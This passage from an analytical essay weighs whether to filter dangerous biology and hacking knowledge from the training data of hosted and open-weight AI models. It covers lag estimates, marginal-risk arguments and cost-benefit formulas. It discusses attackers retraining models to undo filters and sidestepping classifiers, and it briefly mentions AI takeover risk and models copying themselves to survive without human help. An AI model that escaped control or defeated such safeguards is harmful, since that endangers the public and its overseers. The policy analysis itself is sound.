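The possibility of losing control of the weights nearly triples the chance of misuse but raises the filter's benefit only from 2 percentage points to 2.8. If retraining did not help the attacker, and the figure stayed at 60% instead of rising to 90%, the benefit would be 5.8 points. Until filtering becomes harder to undo, a host worried about theft would probably gain more from better security.

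### How far open-weight models trail

Even if a host protects its weights perfectly, an equally capable model may be available to download a few months later. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

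The institute used 70 short tasks that test particular skills, such as finding flaws in web applications, and a smaller set of simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. The main network was "The Last Ones", which the institute later used to test Kimi K3.

| Open-weight model | Kind of test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
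| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes the best open-weight model on each kind of test, not open-weight models in general. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its setup to maximize their performance.

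These figures cover only hacking, so they don't show how quickly open-weight models catch up in biology. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap in general performance at a similar four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

The gap may also change suddenly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that the institute had seen, and it warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would match them as quickly. In July, Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models. But Ruberry reports that by the end of September, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Z.AI had announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so if Anthropic meant Mythos Preview, an open-weight model had matched that advance in about four months. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so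 an independent test would be better evidence.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but someone could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

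The institute describes the gap as preparation time. During those months, defenders can use the leading hosted models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Deployment safeguards are very valuable here because they let defenders use a model while limiting what attackers can do with it. But they can't keep a capability from attackers permanently. Once a comparable model can be downloaded, an attacker has little reason to struggle with a host's classifiers.

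But an unfiltered open-weight model would make the host's filter just as easy to avoid as its classifiers, so the short gap isn't a good argument for filtering the hosted model instead. The gap makes it more important what the developers of open-weight models do, but it doesn't much change Wei's comparison between filters and classifiers on a hosted model.

### Whether filtering one open-weight model achieves anything

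A developer of open-weight models could use the same reasoning to make the marginal-risk argument against filtering. If people can already download an equally capable unfiltered model, an attacker will choose that one. The developer's filter then adds almost no safety, but legitimate users of the filtered model still lose useful knowledge.

Tse and colleagues accept the argument's principle that a release adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. But they point out that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available. A developer that makes the argument should be able to show that the rival model is as dangerous as its own would be without a filter.

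Moonshot's exploit test gives a rough idea of how much a rival model can offset filtering. Removing security material lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 percentage points. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which anyone could already download, scored only 4.8 points below the unfiltered K3.1 Pro. An attacker who could choose between the filtered K3.1 Pro and V4.1-Flash therefore lost about half as much ability as Moonshot removed. These differences may amount to only one or two tasks, so the exact proportion means little, but the same reasoning would apply to a more precise test.

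The example also shows why the argument doesn't excuse every developer. The most capable open-weight model sets the limit on what an attacker can download, so its developer can lower that limit by filtering, while developers of less capable models can't. The argument is therefore weakest for the companies whose choices matter most, such as Moonshot and Z.AI.

A rival also has to match the filtered model in more than one way. An older unfiltered model might know more about a dangerous subject than a new filtered one but be much worse at planning and using tools. An attacker would have to choose between them or do extra work to combine their strengths. Nobody can withdraw the unfiltered models already in circulation, but they don't improve, so their disadvantage in planning and tool use would grow if the developers of the best new models all filtered their training data.

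One developer has to filter first. If every developer waits for the others, each can truthfully claim that its own filter would change little, and none will filter. The first to filter risks losing biologists to an unfiltered rival and gains little safety until others follow. But it can make filtering easier for the others by publishing its classifiers and results, so they don't have to build a filter from scratch.

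Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each new open-weight model is 5% more dangerous than the best one already available. Every developer could call its own contribution small, yet after ten releases the total increase would be 63%. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the trend across releases as well as each individual release.

Common standards would address the marginal-risk argument more directly, because no developer would have to filter alone. Tse and colleagues report some steps toward such standards. A UN scientific panel has called for shared risk thresholds, and China's cybersecurity standards committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on common rules. The EU's code of practice already requires developers of the riskiest open models to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents.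 Under the code, someone who greatly changes a model's capabilities can also count as its new provider, which might cover a company that restores filtered knowledge and publishes the result. As Tse and colleagues describe them, none of these measures requires filtering.

A filtering standard would need to cover only the few companies whose open-weight models come close to the frontier, which makes agreement more realistic. But one capable company that refused to take part could undo much of the benefit. The dispute over distillation also makes cooperation harder. Z.AI, which helped write the framework that Tse and colleagues propose, is one of the companies US security agencies accused of malicious distillation in September 2026.

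Compliance would at least be easier to check than for hosted models. Anyone with enough computing power can test published weights for the knowledge a filter was supposed to remove, without the developer's permission. But the developer can't recall a model once its weights are published, so a useful standard would also need outsiders to test the weights before release.

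## The costs and benefits worked through for each kind of release

A developer should filter its training data if the harm this prevents is worth more than the useful knowledge it removes. That comparison depends on four quantities, and filtering is worthwhile when:

H(1 − s)f > C

*H* is the expected yearly marginal harm from a model with no safeguards, *s* is the share of that harm that other safeguards prevent, *f* is the share of the remaining harm that filtering prevents, and *C* is the yearly value of the knowledge lost. The earlier invented example of a hosted model had *s* = 95% and *f* = 40%.

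### How release changes each term

Hosting mainly raises *s*, because the developer can use classifiers, monitoring and account bans. For someone running an open-weight model privately, *s* is close to zero.

Hosting also helps keep *f* high because users can't retrain the model on the missing material, although web search can still lower *f*. Filtering can therefore be most durable in hosted models, where it is least needed.

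The extra durability can't make up for the smaller benefit. If a host's other safeguards prevent 95% of the harm, a perfect filter can prevent only the remaining 5%. A filter on an equally dangerous open-weight model would prevent as much harm if *f* were 5%.

The effect of release on *H* and *C* is less predictable. Anyone with a browser can use a hosted model. A large open-weight model needs expensive hardware, but an attacker can adapt it to their purpose. *C* may be lower for a host that gives approved scientists a full version, but some scientists can also retrain an open-weight model.

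### Greenblatt's estimate of the harm

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published an estimate of *H* in June 2025, shortly after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025), he estimated that releasing models with that ability as open weights would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than keeping them hosted behind good safeguards. This figure is an average over all possible outcomes. In most years nobody would die, but there would be a small chance of a pandemic that killed millions.

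He put COVID's death toll at about 30 million and thought the releases would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Those inputs give a much lower total:

0.1% × 30 million = 30,000 deaths a year

To reach 100,000, the added probability would have to be about 0.33%, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. The World Health Organization's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, and using that figure would raise the required probability to about 0.45%.

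Greenblatt gives two reasons why the average could be higher than COVID alone suggests. A few pandemics could be far worse than COVID, and a widely reported attack could inspire others, as happens with mass shootings. Either could explain the gap between the average COVID suggests and his estimate of 100,000 deaths, but he doesn't show how he arrived at that number. His reasoning seems compatible with any figure from 30,000 upwards.

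Even the higher number is small compared with the death toll of natural epidemics. One reader calculated that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, which is about 2.4 million people a year at today's population. Greenblatt's estimate would add about 4% to that toll.

### The same filter on two kinds of model

Greenblatt guessed that filtering out virology data, or robustly unlearning it, could cut the risk from open-weight models by a factor of two or three, an *f* of 50% to 67%. He expected attackers to retrain filtered models, but thought this would be a nuisance and might not restore the full capability. He put question marks after both numbers and wrote two months before *Deep Ignorance* appeared. Its results made such a large reduction more plausible, but O'Brien's later doubts are a reason to use a lower number.

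To compare deaths with lost knowledge, we need a monetary value for both. Greenblatt used $1 million to $10 million per life, partly to account for a pandemic's wider economic damage. The table uses $5 million, which makes *H* worth $500 billion a year. The table also assumes that a hosted model without safeguards would be as dangerous as an open-weight one. The 95% figure for the host's safeguards is illustrative, as are all the values of *f* except Greenblatt's 50% and 67%.

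| Model and filter | *s* | *f* | Deaths prevented per year | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, risk halved | 0% | 50% | 50,000 | $250 billion |
| Open-weight, risk cut to a third | 0% | 67% | 67,000 | $333 billion |
| Open-weight, filter almost completely undone | 0% | 5% | 5,000 | $25 billion |
| Hosted, risk halved | 95% | 50% | 2,500 | $12.5 billion |
| Hosted, more durable filter | 95% | 80% | 4,000 | $20 billion |
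| Hosted, search replaces most of the missing knowledge | 95% | 5% | 250 | $1.25 billion |

The same filter is worth 20 times as much on the open-weight model. Even after attackers undo almost all of its effect, it prevents more deaths than the durable filter does on the hosted model.

These figures cover all open-weight models of this kind together. A single developer would prevent much less harm by filtering its own model if people could download an equally capable unfiltered one.

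### Other estimates of the harm

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used a more detailed model and reached a lower estimate. He considered only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. He estimated how many people could make such a virus, how many would try, how many would be stopped, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people it would kill.

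Righetti then supposed that AI enabled a further 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks. The number of people able to engineer a virus would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. Deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. He values the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave a smaller median increase, from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000.

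Righetti's estimate is probably closer to Greenblatt's than it looks. Multiplying his 1.05% chance of an epidemic by his average of 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000 deaths a year, which suggests his 14,000 is a median. His 90% range runs from 1,200 to 305,000, so a small chance of very high numbers would pull the average well above the median. If the uncertainty follows a log-normal curve, a common choice for quantities this skewed, the average increase would be roughly 50,000 to 70,000 deaths a year. This comparison should use the average, because rare catastrophes account for most of the expected harm.

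Some critics think few people, however capable, want to carry out a biological attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the US alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Greenblatt accepts that there are few potential bioterrorists, but he doubts that anyone can confidently rule out a handful of slightly competent attempts.

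In Righetti's model, raising science graduates' success rate in the laboratory to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year if nothing else changes. If instead the share of graduates who attempt bioterrorism rises to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. Both changes together raise expected deaths above 100,000. *H* therefore depends heavily on whether AI makes bioterrorism more attractive as well as easier, which is very hard to measure in advance.

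Laboratory evidence has made forecasters slightly less worried. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts about the eight-week trial of novices described earlier, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median respondent expected 27% of the novices with language models to complete three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. After learning this, respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. But when asked to imagine a later trial in which models made novices five times as successful, they raised it to 0.7%. The trial is a good reason to doubt high estimates of the risk from mid-2025 models, but a weaker reason to doubt them for newer models.

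The cost of running the largest models may also lower *H*. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that far more people can download a leading model than can get the hardware to run it. The argument is about hacking, but it should apply to biology too. It becomes less reassuring once smaller models are as capable.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that a small AI-assisted attack would probably alarm governments into acting before a huge one happened. He notes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents killed nobody, and he expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. But the median is a poor guide to expected deaths, which come mostly from rare successes. Governments also can't recall weights that people have already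 downloaded, so a ban after the first attack might come too late. Alexander acknowledges that AI could improve so quickly that no small attack happens first.

### Where the verdict flips

Nobody has measured *C*, and the available economic figures are only loosely related to it. Greenblatt compared the expected deaths with the economic benefits of releasing weights instead of only hosting the same models. Given the value he placed on each life, the benefits would have to be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year (about 0.1% to 1% of GDP) to match the harm, and he doubted they were that large. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites an estimate that open-source software contributes about 2.2% of GDP. If open-weight AI contributed as much, the benefits would exceed the harm he estimated. But that figure covers all open-source software, and people would keep many of AI's benefits if developers only hosted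 their models.

Filtering also gives up much less than withholding the weights would. If open-weight models add 1% to world GDP, or about $1 trillion a year, and filtering loses 1% of that benefit, *C* would be $10 billion a year. Both percentages are invented, but they give a starting point.

A survey of 46 experts offers a rough guide to *s*. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%. That rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell back to 0.4% if developers also kept their weights closed and guarded against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove most of the added risk:

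(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 89%

Screening DNA orders would also hinder people using open-weight models, so not all of the 89% comes from hosting. An *s* of 95% may therefore be optimistic.

The next table gives the smallest *f* at which filtering is worthwhile, with *C* fixed at $10 billion. "Never" means that even a perfect filter would cost more than it was worth.

| Estimate of *H* | Open-weight, *s* = 0% | Hosted, *s* = 89% | Hosted, *s* = 95% |
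|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's total: 100,000 deaths, $500 billion | 2% | 18% | 40% |
| Greenblatt's stated inputs: 30,000 deaths, $150 billion | 7% | 61% | Never |
| Righetti: 12,000 deaths, about $100 billion | 10% | 91% | Never |

Filtering is worthwhile for open-weight models even if the estimates contain large errors. A filter that prevents a tenth of the harm is worthwhile even with Righetti's lower figure. For hosted models, changing almost any assumption changes the conclusion. When *s* is 95%, the unexplained difference between Greenblatt's inputs and his total is enough to reverse it.

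The case for filtering open-weight models could still fail if the filter removed too much. If *C* were $100 billion, *f* would have to be at least 20% for filtering to break even using Greenblatt's total, and only a perfect filter would break even using Righetti's estimate. *C* could be that large if Jerry Wei is right about how broad an effective filter has to be.

It could also fail if *f* fell quickly after release. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the effective cost of computing falls by a factor of 1.4 to 4.2 each year, which makes any filter cheaper to undo, and it recommends using such safeguards to gain time for other defences. If *f* started at 50% and halved every year, then with Greenblatt's total the filter would prevent 87,500 deaths over three years instead of 150,000. Preventing those deaths would still be worth far more than the $30 billion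 of knowledge lost over the same period.

### Why Greenblatt would filter but not campaign against release

Greenblatt thinks any company releasing open weights at this level should at least filter out virology data and publicly support better screening of DNA orders, and he thinks it is worth pressing companies to do both. He expects the releases to kill many people, but he doesn't campaign against them, and he advises others who worry mainly about an AI takeover not to either.

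His reason is that he considers the later risks from much more powerful AI far larger. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%, and expects perhaps 20% of people to die from takeover and other causes, which would be about 1.6 billion deaths. He thinks open weights reduce these risks, because researchers outside AI companies can examine a model's internal workings and retrain it freely, and because the public learns what AI can do. To offset 100,000 deaths, a year of releases would need to reduce those later deaths by only a tiny fraction:

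100,000 / 1.6 billion ≈ 0.006%

Greenblatt doesn't make this calculation, but it explains how he can accept so many expected deaths. It also shows that his position is weak, because nobody could measure an effect that small and it might go the other way. He concedes that open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad overall. If the releases increased later deaths by 0.006%, they would double the harm instead of cancelling it out. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, but that isn't evidence that open release helps.

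Filtering largely avoids this dispute. Someone studying whether a model deceives its users rarely needs the model to know virology. A filter can therefore reduce expected deaths while preserving nearly all the research benefits that Greenblatt values, so he can support it without deciding whether release is good overall.

Greenblatt also has a political reason not to campaign. Open weights are popular, and he thinks a fight with their supporters would be politically damaging. Alexander is neutral for a similar reason. He would rather save political capital for dangers that will come without warning. But Greenblatt doesn't endorse the releases. He calls them "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and wants people to hold companies to the safety commitments they have already made.

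Readers who commented on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* questioned its estimates of both the harms and the benefits of release. One thought its figure of a 0.1% added chance of a pandemic was too low. Another pointed out that open weights would also give near-leading AI to states such as North Korea, which might be able to retrain a large model but not build one. A third said safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models from DeepSeek and mostly worked with smaller ones. If so, developers could provide much of the research benefit by releasing only small models, which reach dangerous levels of capability later. The same reader thought filtering small models would cost less, because customers who want the most capable model already choose a larger one.

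Greenblatt tolerated open release of the models of mid-2025, but he thinks it will probably become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He would also see less benefit in open release if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their hosted models. Judging by O'Brien's more recent experience with agents, the best hosted models may now be close to providing that 50% speedup, with open-weight models some months behind.
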